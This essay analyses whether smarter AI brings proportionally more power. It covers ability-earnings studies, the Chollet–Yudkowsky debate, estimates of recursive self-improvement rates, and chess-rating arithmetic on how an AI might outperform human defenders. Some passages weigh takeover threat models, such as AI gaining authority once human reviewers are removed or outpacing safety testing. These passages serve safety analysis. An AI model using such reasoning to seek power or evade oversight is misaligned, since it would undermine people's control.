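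Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found something closer to Patel's picture in the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory military exam. Men with higher wages generally had higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which about one person in six exceeds. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than men who earned slightly less. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige between jobs such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to the men's ability.

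The Swedish result shows how able successful people are, but it doesn't show how much ability helps people succeed. Suppose 1,000 extremely able people each have a 10% chance of getting a top job, and 100,000 moderately able people each have a 1% chance. About 100 of the first group and 1,000 of the second will get one. About 91% of the people in top jobs will then be only moderately able, even though extreme ability makes success ten times as likely. Patel's remark that physicists don't run the world has the same weakness, because brilliant physicists are rare and few of them try to run any organization larger than a laboratory.

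Luck can strengthen the effect. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a mathematical model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. In the model, the most successful people are less skilled on average than the moderately successful, because a lucky start can take an ordinary person to the top and ordinary people far outnumber highly skilled ones. Keuschnigg and colleagues explain the plateau in Sweden in a similar way, and also cite family money and connections.

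The plateau may also be specific to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish military tests and found that average ability rose more steeply near the top. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average ability rank of about 60 out of 100, compared with 68 at the 90th percentile and 80 in the top 1%. Earnings at each level of ability also rose across the whole range, slightly more steeply at the top. Terviö couldn't explain the difference from Sweden. He and two colleagues later found the same pattern in Norway, using records of more than 350,000 men in each country, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

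Evidence from Finland still gives Patel some support. The Finnish army also tests recruits on personality traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Scores on this test had almost the same relationship with later earnings as cognitive scores did. Ability seems to help at every level, but so do other traits. None of these studies measures power directly, and a surgeon may earn more than a mayor but have less power.

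### Beyond the human range

We could learn little about superintelligence from these studies even if they agreed perfectly, because IQ is based on rank and has no meaning far outside the population that sets the scale. About one person in 740 has a score of 145 or higher. A score of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, which is roughly nine times the number of people alive. Once a machine outranks everyone, nobody can place it on that scale by counting the people it outranks.

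The people in the studies also all had human brains that worked at about the same speed, one body each, and a few decades to build a career. Someone who studied only the finalists in a 100-metre race might conclude that tiny gains in speed decide who wins, or that a good start matters more, but wouldn't learn what a motorcycle could do. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* found that even among people, the links between ability and wealth departed from a straight line mostly at the extremes of the range, which are closest to where anyone would have to extrapolate.

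Career success is also partly relative. If everyone in Finland became twice as good at mathematics, still only 1% could be in the top 1% of earners. Studies that compare people's ranks therefore can't show how much a whole population would gain from greater ability, or how much an outsider would gain from being far more able than everyone else.

Some of these differences favour humans. A person of average intelligence can open a bank account, sign a contract and stand for election, while an AI has to find people who will do these things for it. A neighbour who has returned borrowed tools for 20 years has earned trust that a newly built AI lacks, however clever it is.

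### Humans and chimpanzees

The most common reply to doubts that intelligence brings power is to compare humans with chimpanzees, whose fate humans control. Yudkowsky also uses this comparison to argue about how fast AI might improve itself. The comparison's strength as an argument about power depends on whether human power comes from better individual brains or from knowledge that people have accumulated over many generations.

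The timing of humanity's rise suggests that its power came from accumulated knowledge more than from intelligence alone. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and people with brains of roughly modern size have existed for around 300,000 years. For most of that time they lived in small hunter-gatherer groups. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and steam power is only about 300 years old. If brains alone gave people control over the planet, it's hard to see why it took so long.

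People who lose access to the right knowledge can do very badly. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for many generations. The explorers were presumably as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they ate nardoo, a local fern, without knowing how to prepare it safely.

Brains must still matter, because chimpanzees can't acquire human culture even when people try to teach it to them. In the late 1940s two American psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and after years of training she could say about four words. Her vocal tract was part of the problem, but chimpanzees who learned signs instead never got close to human language either.

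A simple model shows how brains and culture could work together. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a share r of everything it knows. Its stock of knowledge eventually settles at

1/(1 − r)

A group that passes on half of what it knows ends up with 2 units of knowledge, one that passes on 90% ends up with 10, and one that passes on 99% ends up with 100. A modest improvement in learning and teaching, from 90% to 99%, therefore makes the group ten times as knowledgeable. Real cultures are far more complicated, but the model explains how a small difference between brains could have enormous consequences. It could also explain why chimpanzees gained so little from being cleverer than mice.

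If individual brains explain human power, people who expect catastrophe have an easier argument, because a much smarter AI would gain power without anyone's cooperation. If culture explains it, a lone superintelligence looks less threatening, because it would resemble Burke and Wills, explorers who died in the Australian outback, more than the British Empire. But AI systems aren't cut off from human culture, since they learn from a large part of what people have written, and they can copy files to one another without loss.

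That last advantage may be smaller than it sounds. Writing, printing and computers already let people preserve nearly everything they choose to record, so r can't rise much further for recorded knowledge. Greater intelligence alone might therefore not let an AI repeat the leap from chimpanzees to humans. But AI might make another leap by sharing skills, which people find hard to write down. A surgeon takes years to train a successor, whereas a company can copy a trained AI in minutes. Nobody knows whether copying skills would matter as much as language did.

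In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, including AI, and not because of human biology, so better AI improves human abilities too. The blogger Scott Alexander had objected that humans evolving on the African savanna faced no pressure to become as good as possible at forecasting. They replied that this misses their point, since they are talking about trained people with modern tools. Their answer works if a person with a tool can do something the tool can't do alone. In chess, which they accept as an exception, the person now adds little or nothing.

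Humans gained power by cooperating with one another, and never needed chimpanzees to trust them, obey them or repair their equipment. AI systems could likewise cooperate mainly with one another, but for now they need people to supply electricity, make computer chips and fix machines. Patel's argument about trust and authority is strongest while AI systems depend on people for this work, and would weaken if robots took it over.

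### Capability and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have confused people's reasoning, and they propose separating capability from power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). On this view, an AI might diagnose patients better than any doctor but still have no power to change how a hospital treats them. The hospital would have to buy it, connect it to patient records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade its doctors to use it.

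AI as Normal Technology divides AI's path from research to widespread use into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, individuals learn to use it, and organizations and laws adapt. It reports that hardly anyone used AI models that reason before answering for nearly a year after the first ones came out, until the launch of GPT-5 made ChatGPT switch to them automatically. Changing institutions can take far longer. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

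Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many limits on an AI's power are outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This is a clear version of the diminishing-returns objection because it would hold however fast capability grew. They add that many of these limits *should* be outside the AI, so their claim is partly a recommendation, which people could ignore. For example, a company could quickly remove one of these limits by letting an AI approve payments without human review.

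Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also criticize writers who expect artificial general intelligence to dissolve human institutions. Farrell and Shalizi are right that organizations do more than process information. A court's decision settles a dispute because both sides have to accept it, so a machine that reasons better than the judge can't replace her until people give its decisions the same authority. That requirement protects institutions from AI that nobody has authorized, but officials could still choose to hand their decisions over to AI.

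Slow adoption is better evidence about benefits than about danger. AI can't transform medicine until thousands of hospitals change how they work, but a harmful system might need only one company to deploy it. Old technology can also be easy to attack even though it's hard to replace. Narayanan and Kapoor base their economic argument on barriers to adoption, and their safety argument mainly on the view that people can control AI without first aligning it with human values. They say a reader could coherently accept one argument and reject the other.

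They also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, this limit offers less protection than it seems to, because most people with power get others to act by paying them, promising them something or joining them in a cause they already support, not by persuading them to act against their interests.

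### More code, but few more releases

Software development is an unusually good test of whether better tools lead to more finished work, because programmers adopted AI early and record each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that suggest the next few lines of code to agents that complete whole tasks alone.

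The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted all the kinds of tool, compared with what they would have produced without them. A commit is a saved set of related changes. A pull request is a request for other people to review changes and add them to the project. A release is a version published for use.

| Stage of the work | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
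| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks such as reviewing code. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If A is the amount of code and H is the human effort that has to follow it, and both start at 1 and matter equally, this elasticity makes finished output

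(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5, which would let output at most double. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the example shows how severe a bottleneck can be when people's work doesn't speed up.

The steepest fall in the table is probably weak evidence of bottlenecks, because AI can write long programs where a person would write short ones, and nobody benefits from the extra lines. The fall from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases is more informative, though each release might contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly. Developers also choose when to adopt AI, and may do so as they start a busy project. The researchers tested for the effect of this timing by applying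 the same method to tools that don't use AI.

Other studies show how much the estimates depend on the tools and the measure. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI was writing 29% of a common type of code in the United States, but had raised programmers' online contributions by only 3.6%. Demirer and colleagues mention a randomized trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower.

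Demirer and colleagues looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch, measured by ratings or downloads, hadn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. It isn't clear from the data whether the new apps are worse or people need longer to discover them.

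Total use is also a strange test of power. People have limited time for apps, so a company with much better AI might take most of its rivals' customers without increasing the total. The marketplaces also don't include software that companies write for themselves, which might be where AI helps most.

The gap between code and releases may be temporary. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Autonomous coding agents are much newer than computers were in 1987, and many companies are still working out how to use them. If releases catch up with commits over the next few years, human review will have been a temporary bottleneck. The case for a lasting limit will be much stronger if releases stay near 1.3 times their old level even as AI keeps improving.

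Demirer and colleagues expect the outcome to depend partly on whether AI writes code that needs less review or takes over more of the later work. Reviewers slow down releases, but they are also the most likely to notice when an AI has put something harmful in the code. A company that removes them to release faster will get more from its AI's intelligence, but will also give the AI some of the authority that Patel considers the real source of power.

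## Do returns also shrink when AI improves AI?

Unlike most developers on GitHub, people who build AI systems write code that can make the next AI better at writing code. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea of this feedback loop to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. AI companies now call the process recursive self-improvement.

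Good's conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that, if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, the machine's ability will grow faster than the difficulty.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the popular neural network library Keras, argued against the idea in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

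Chollet begins by arguing that intelligence depends on its situation, because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and says that children who grow up in the wild can't learn language later. He concludes that improving the brain alone can't raise intelligence indefinitely, just as a faster conveyor belt can't raise a factory's output on its own. In an older interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he also objects that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an unstated definition of intelligence.

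Chollet also argues that if brains mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional control over their surroundings and would solve the great open problems, which they mostly don't. He thinks building an AI smarter than a person takes a whole civilization, with its books, computers and institutions. Because no single person can do it, he expects that no single AI will be able to build something greater than itself.

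He also points out that feedback loops are common. Better manufacturing robots help make better robots, and rich investors use their profits to become richer. He writes that these loops don't explode, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks or somebody resists. His main example is science. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous 50 years, and that researchers now need longer training and work in narrower fields.

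The essay's title says an explosion is impossible, but most of these arguments are about returns. If bottlenecks always appear, self-improvement might be slow but still continue for a very long time.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet supports his claim that no intelligence is truly general with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most possible problems contain no pattern at all, while the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of

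(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about two-thirds. It can learn any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73% heads. A person is more general still, because a person would notice if a coin alternated between heads and tails, while the rule would settle on 50%.

This convincingly answers the claim that one mind can't be more general than another, but it doesn't show that greater generality brings large gains. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time at random, no forecaster can expect to call more than 73% of the flips correctly, and the simple rule gets close to the right answer after a couple of hundred flips.

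On exceptional people, Yudkowsky answers that Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, and that Einstein couldn't have had a complex mental ability that everyone else lacked. If an adaptation needs ten parts and half the population carries each part, only one person in 1,024 will have all ten, which is too few for evolution to refine it. Differences between people therefore can't show the limits of a machine with a different design. He is right, but this only removes Chollet's evidence. Yudkowsky says it's easy to imagine a world in which a brain 100 times the size of the mathematician John von Neumann's could do vastly more, despite the limits of what von Neumann himself achieved, but it's also easy to imagine a world in which it couldn't.

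Yudkowsky's best counterexample to the argument about civilization is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. A single system can therefore improve at a task faster than a civilization, and Yudkowsky asks why designing AI should be different. One possible reason is that a Go program can play an enormous number of games and get a definite result from each, while an AI researcher may have to train a large model for months to find out whether an idea works.

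He also mentions a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who, led by four chess masters, planned their moves together online. This is better evidence about returns, because it suggests many slightly weaker thinkers can't easily make up for the lack of a slightly better one. But Kasparov's opponents could play only one move at a time, whereas a large research community can work on many problems at once.

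#### Growth and limits

Chollet writes that no complex real-world system keeps growing exponentially, and that self-improving systems such as science improve roughly linearly. Yudkowsky says world economic output refutes this, because it has grown exponentially. He attributes that growth to people finding ways around bottlenecks, which he says is why the economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200.

The graph refutes "linear" but not diminishing returns, because people also put more and more into the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on industries from farming to semiconductors, in which steady growth required ever more research effort. Exponential progress can therefore hide shrinking returns. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that science has advanced linearly in recent history. He blames bureaucracies, which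 he doesn't think would hold back a single unified AI, but he doesn't defend this explanation in detail.

Yudkowsky also accuses Chollet of a fallacy that Arbital calls "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a flame-resistant suit won't save anyone standing next to it. Similarly, the speed of light and the supply of atoms would eventually stop an AI from improving, but this is no reason to think it would stop at a safe level.

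That fully answers anyone who says AI must be safe because its growth has a limit, but it only partly answers someone who argues that growth will slow down soon, because that person is making a claim about where the limit is. Yudkowsky makes the related point that an AI's need for *some* experience doesn't prove that it needs enough to slow it down much, though nobody has shown that the amount is small either.

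#### A thousand times faster, fifty times the progress

Yudkowsky concedes the most in the reply that deals most directly with diminishing returns. Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks him to imagine that AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers. He says they might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would have to choose smaller experiments that need less computing power. He also thinks that if today's researchers had processors 1,000 times as fast, they would progress at most five times faster.

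These are guesses, but even a fiftyfold gain would fit a year of progress into about a week. Someone who accepts these guesses can believe that returns diminish steeply and still expect AI to transform its own development.

It isn't clear from the guesses what would happen if researchers became faster still. If Amdahl's law is the reason the first thousandfold speedup in thinking made progress only 50 times faster, even infinitely fast thinking would make it only about 53 times faster. But if every thousandfold speedup multiplied the rate of progress by 50, a second one would make it 2,500 times faster in total.

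In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky offers human evolution as one piece of evidence that returns on cognitive reinvestment can increase. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should enlarge them only while the benefit outweighs the extra energy they need. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, and he infers that additional brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too.

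The inference is reasonable, but natural selection rewards surviving offspring, and a larger brain may have become more useful because there was more culture to learn. The evolution of larger brains is evidence that returns to intelligence can rise for a while, though it gives little idea of how hard it would be for an AI to improve its own design.

#### Chollet's more recent views

In 2026 Chollet talked mostly about what current AI lacks. Fast Company Middle East interviewed him about ARC-AGI-3, a test he created, in *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, which reports his long-held view that AI models have trouble with unfamiliar situations. In the Lightcone podcast episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), he discusses trying to build intelligence from first principles instead of making existing systems larger.

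Trouble with unfamiliar situations is a different obstacle from the bottlenecks described in his 2017 essay. Even if a system got much better at unfamiliar puzzles, training its successor could still take months.

### When would the loop run away?

Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky calculated how strong the feedback would have to be. CITP tried a simple version in January 2018, in another post from the series that replied to Kelly. It starts from computer chess, where programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Suppose that designing AI is similar, and that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a time T, its intelligence would be roughly

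T × log(T)

Using natural logarithms, the machine's intelligence is about 23 after 10 units of time, 461 after 100 and 6,908 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in time here multiplies intelligence by only 15 to 20, barely faster than linear growth, so the machine would keep improving itself forever without an intelligence explosion.

The post's author thinks diminishing returns of this kind are very plausible in machine design, but accepts that nobody knows. Chess is weak evidence for them because of its rating scale. A 100-point advantage gives a player odds of a little under 2 to 1, and a 1,000-point advantage gives odds of more than 300 to 1. So when ratings rise in a straight line, the odds of beating an older program grow exponentially.

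Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures an AI by how much research it can do rather than by a chess rating. In its example, AI does all AI research and the amount of computer hardware stays fixed. At first the hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. The question is how many papers the next doubling takes.

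| Doubling | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2nd | 6 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Returns to research diminish in both cases, because each doubling takes more papers than the last. But in the second case the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed, so progress accelerates. The doubling times add up to eight months, by which point the formula gives infinite efficiency, though in reality physical limits would intervene. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before. A sceptic therefore has to show that finding ideas gets harder faster than the workforce grows, not just that it gets harder.

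Forethought uses r for the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the whole explosion takes less than three months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as capable in a little under a year. Forethought thinks this is roughly as fast as AI improves now with the help of more hardware and money. Even a slowing feedback loop could therefore bring one more year of very rapid progress.

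#### Estimates of r

The best estimates come from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. It put r at about 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best way to use limited resources), 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of these estimates are above 1, but they rely on rough measures of research effort, such as the number of people working in a field.

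Forethought raises these figures to allow for improvements that efficiency doesn't capture, and guesses that r is currently between 1 and 4. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and could try ideas that only worked at the new scale. With fixed hardware, the easy ideas might run out sooner. The final range has 1 near its middle, so it supports the claim that an explosion is possible but doesn't justify confidence that one would happen.

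Time may be a harder obstacle to overcome. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can't become infinite on a particular date unless the time for each round of AI improving AI quickly approaches zero. If every generation takes three months to train, there can be only four a year. If those four multiplied ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, ability would grow 1,024-fold that year and faster still in later years, but it would remain finite on any given date.

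Forethought expects training runs to get shorter because researchers could use part of each efficiency gain to save time. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still train the new model with ten times as much effective compute. This would work only if they kept finding large gains, and any part of a gain used to shorten training couldn't also be used to make the model more capable.

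### How strong is the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues use recent data to estimate whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities:

- how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort, which they put at 1
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5

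The loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1, so the middle quantity has to be more than about 0.15. Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Each additional point would therefore have to make AI research about 15% more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Unlike most arguments about returns to intelligence, the calculation can show whether the loop is strong enough without an agreed unit of intelligence. Changing the unit makes one of the last two quantities larger and the other smaller by the same factor, so their product stays the same.

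Cunningham and colleagues compare the 15% threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, and the loop would be a little more than half as strong as it needs to be. To reach the threshold over the same period, the engineers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive.

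#### How far the estimate can move

Even 9% is probably too high, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their work is only part of AI research. In a survey by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, technical workers reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These figures would reduce the gain to between 2% and 4% a point, making the loop about four to seven times too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam also concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, though he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

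Other reasonable assumptions give the opposite result. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cite an estimate of ten times. If the higher figure is right and research effort has grown no faster than they assume, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 10 points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last 6 raised that to 4 times. Each of the last 6 points would then be worth about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so the loop may be getting stronger.

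Two members of the team, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is useful for identifying what needs to be measured, but one better estimate could change its result.

#### Bottlenecks in AI research

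AI research needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. If a laboratory had ten times as many AI researchers but the same chips, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. Past improvements in algorithms may also have depended on ever larger training runs. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals the amount of computing used for training, multiplied by either that same amount or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of computing, capability can never exceed 100, however good the algorithms get.

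AI may also improve some parts of its own software much faster than others. If a model uses equal amounts of computing on two processes and AI nearly eliminates the computing one of them needs, the model becomes at most twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. A routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth to come in spurts that slow when AI reaches a part it can't improve.

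Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that a lack of data could also hold back a fully automated cycle of AI research. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* points out that an AI may be good at writing code well before it can negotiate to buy a collection of undigitized scientific papers. It also notes that people thought algorithm design was relatively safe from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve started doing it.

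#### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output, though Anthropic says these figures probably exaggerate the real gain.

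The company also let AI agents work on whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving the problem after at least 800 combined hours of work. This result is more impressive than a count of lines of code. But people still chose the problem, and choosing what to work on may be one of the last parts of research that AI learns to do well.

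Cunningham and colleagues report that in an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 won about half the time. They also say that leading models usually outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimize a program, but rarely fix complex bugs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that the company considers the tools valuable, but it measures the computing they use, not the research that results, and the share may have started very low.

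METR made a more direct estimate in November 2026, in a report that Anthropic commissioned. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic's models improved as much on benchmarks in the last year as they previously would have in two, and METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding. This implies that without that help, the company would have made about 1.2 years of progress instead of 2. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the public version, supposedly because it might help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The company was about to sell shares to the public at the time, and a story about rapidly improving AI could help it do so.

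If METR is roughly right, AI's contribution to AI research is already large, but much smaller than the growth in code suggests. The amount of code grew eightfold and the pace of progress at most doubled, though the two figures cover different periods. The gap probably comes partly from code that didn't matter much and partly from limited computing power. A doubled pace also doesn't mean that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips.

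Predictions reflect this uncertainty. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. A sceptic who considers an explosion unlikely might also agree that it could happen. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Such a system would automate the research, but progress could still slow if r were below 1.

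### Fast self-improvement and power

An AI could improve itself very quickly without gaining much power, because the skills that make it a better AI researcher may not be the ones it needs elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones help the AI to improve itself further. An AI might therefore become a thousand times better at making programs efficient but little better at running a factory or judging whom to trust.

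They expect the fastest progress where a computer can check the answers, as in programming, games and much of mathematics. Progress might remain slow in areas where success is hard to measure or takes years to appear. But they also describe how narrow progress could spread. An AI that was trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn new skills from very few examples, and could then use it to learn almost anything.

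Even if an AI improved broadly, it's unclear how much more it could do as a result. CITP notes that computing power grew about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human life. It argues that each doubling adds only a little to things people value, such as health. But CITP's post appeared before companies used that computing power to build today's language models. The benefits of computing may have come late, so it isn't clear that its returns were permanently low.

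The speed of self-improvement determines how an AI's intelligence changes over time, while returns to intelligence determine what it can achieve at each level. Fast self-improvement can therefore add less power than self-improvement that stalls after a smaller gain. Suppose an AI starts at 1 unit of intelligence and becomes 1,000 times as intelligent in a year. On the I/(I+1) curve from the first section, its power would not quite double. If self-improvement instead stalled after a tenfold gain, but power grew with the square of intelligence, the AI would become 100 times as powerful.

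A catastrophe doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that AI systems are less likely to improve themselves than people usually assume, but accepts that humans might build a dangerous superintelligence without help from AI.

Speed would still matter if returns were low, because it affects how long people have to react. Cunningham and colleagues expect that rapid self-improvement would leave less time to develop safeguards, and that a company with a small technical lead could end up with far more capable systems than its rivals. A laboratory that built five generations of AI in a year would have about ten weeks to test each one. If proper testing took six months, the laboratory would have to pause or use each AI to build the next before its tests were finished.

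## If returns shrink, does the case for catastrophe fail?

If each further gain in intelligence brings less power, a cure for Alzheimer's disease could remain out of reach for decades, however intelligent machines become. An AI in conflict with people would have an easier task, because it would only have to outperform them. It could still do so by a wide margin even if diminishing returns made it much less powerful than its intelligence would suggest.

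### Relative advantage

Chess ratings make this easy to calculate. In the Elo rating system, a player with a lead of d points over an opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points makes a player ten times as likely to win as the opponent, according to Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*.

Chess programs have needed large increases in computing power to gain rating points. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, traced chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times as much computing power went with about 242 more points. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had expected about 200, or 60 for each doubling. The table uses 60 as an illustration and treats computing power as a rough stand-in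 for intelligence.

| Computing power compared with the opponent's | Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 199 | 0.76 |
| 100 times | 399 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 times | 598 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,196 | 0.999 |

Each further 200 points takes ten times as much computing power, as on the logarithmic curve in the first section. But a player with 1,000 times its opponent's computing power is 600 points ahead and still scores 97%.

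This is a good reply to anyone who infers safety from diminishing returns alone, but it assumes that the opponent does not improve. If people use AI too, a system with 1,000 times the computing power of its makers' first model might have only twice that of the systems defending people. Its expected score against those systems would then be 0.59.

Defenders may also need only a draw. An expected score of 0.76 could mean winning 76% of games and losing the rest, or winning 52% and drawing 48%. The weaker side avoids defeat in 24% of games in the first case and 48% in the second. The vast majority of games between top chess programs end in draws, as Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* reports. Extra thinking also helps less as play approaches perfection. *Useful data*, a collection of test results for the chess program Stockfish, implies that giving one version eight times as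 long to think added about 123 rating points in fast games, but only 64 in games six times as slow. When the slow games began from lopsided positions, where a draw is less likely, the extra time added 118. How much a lead in skill matters therefore depends partly on how easily a careful defender can hold a level position.

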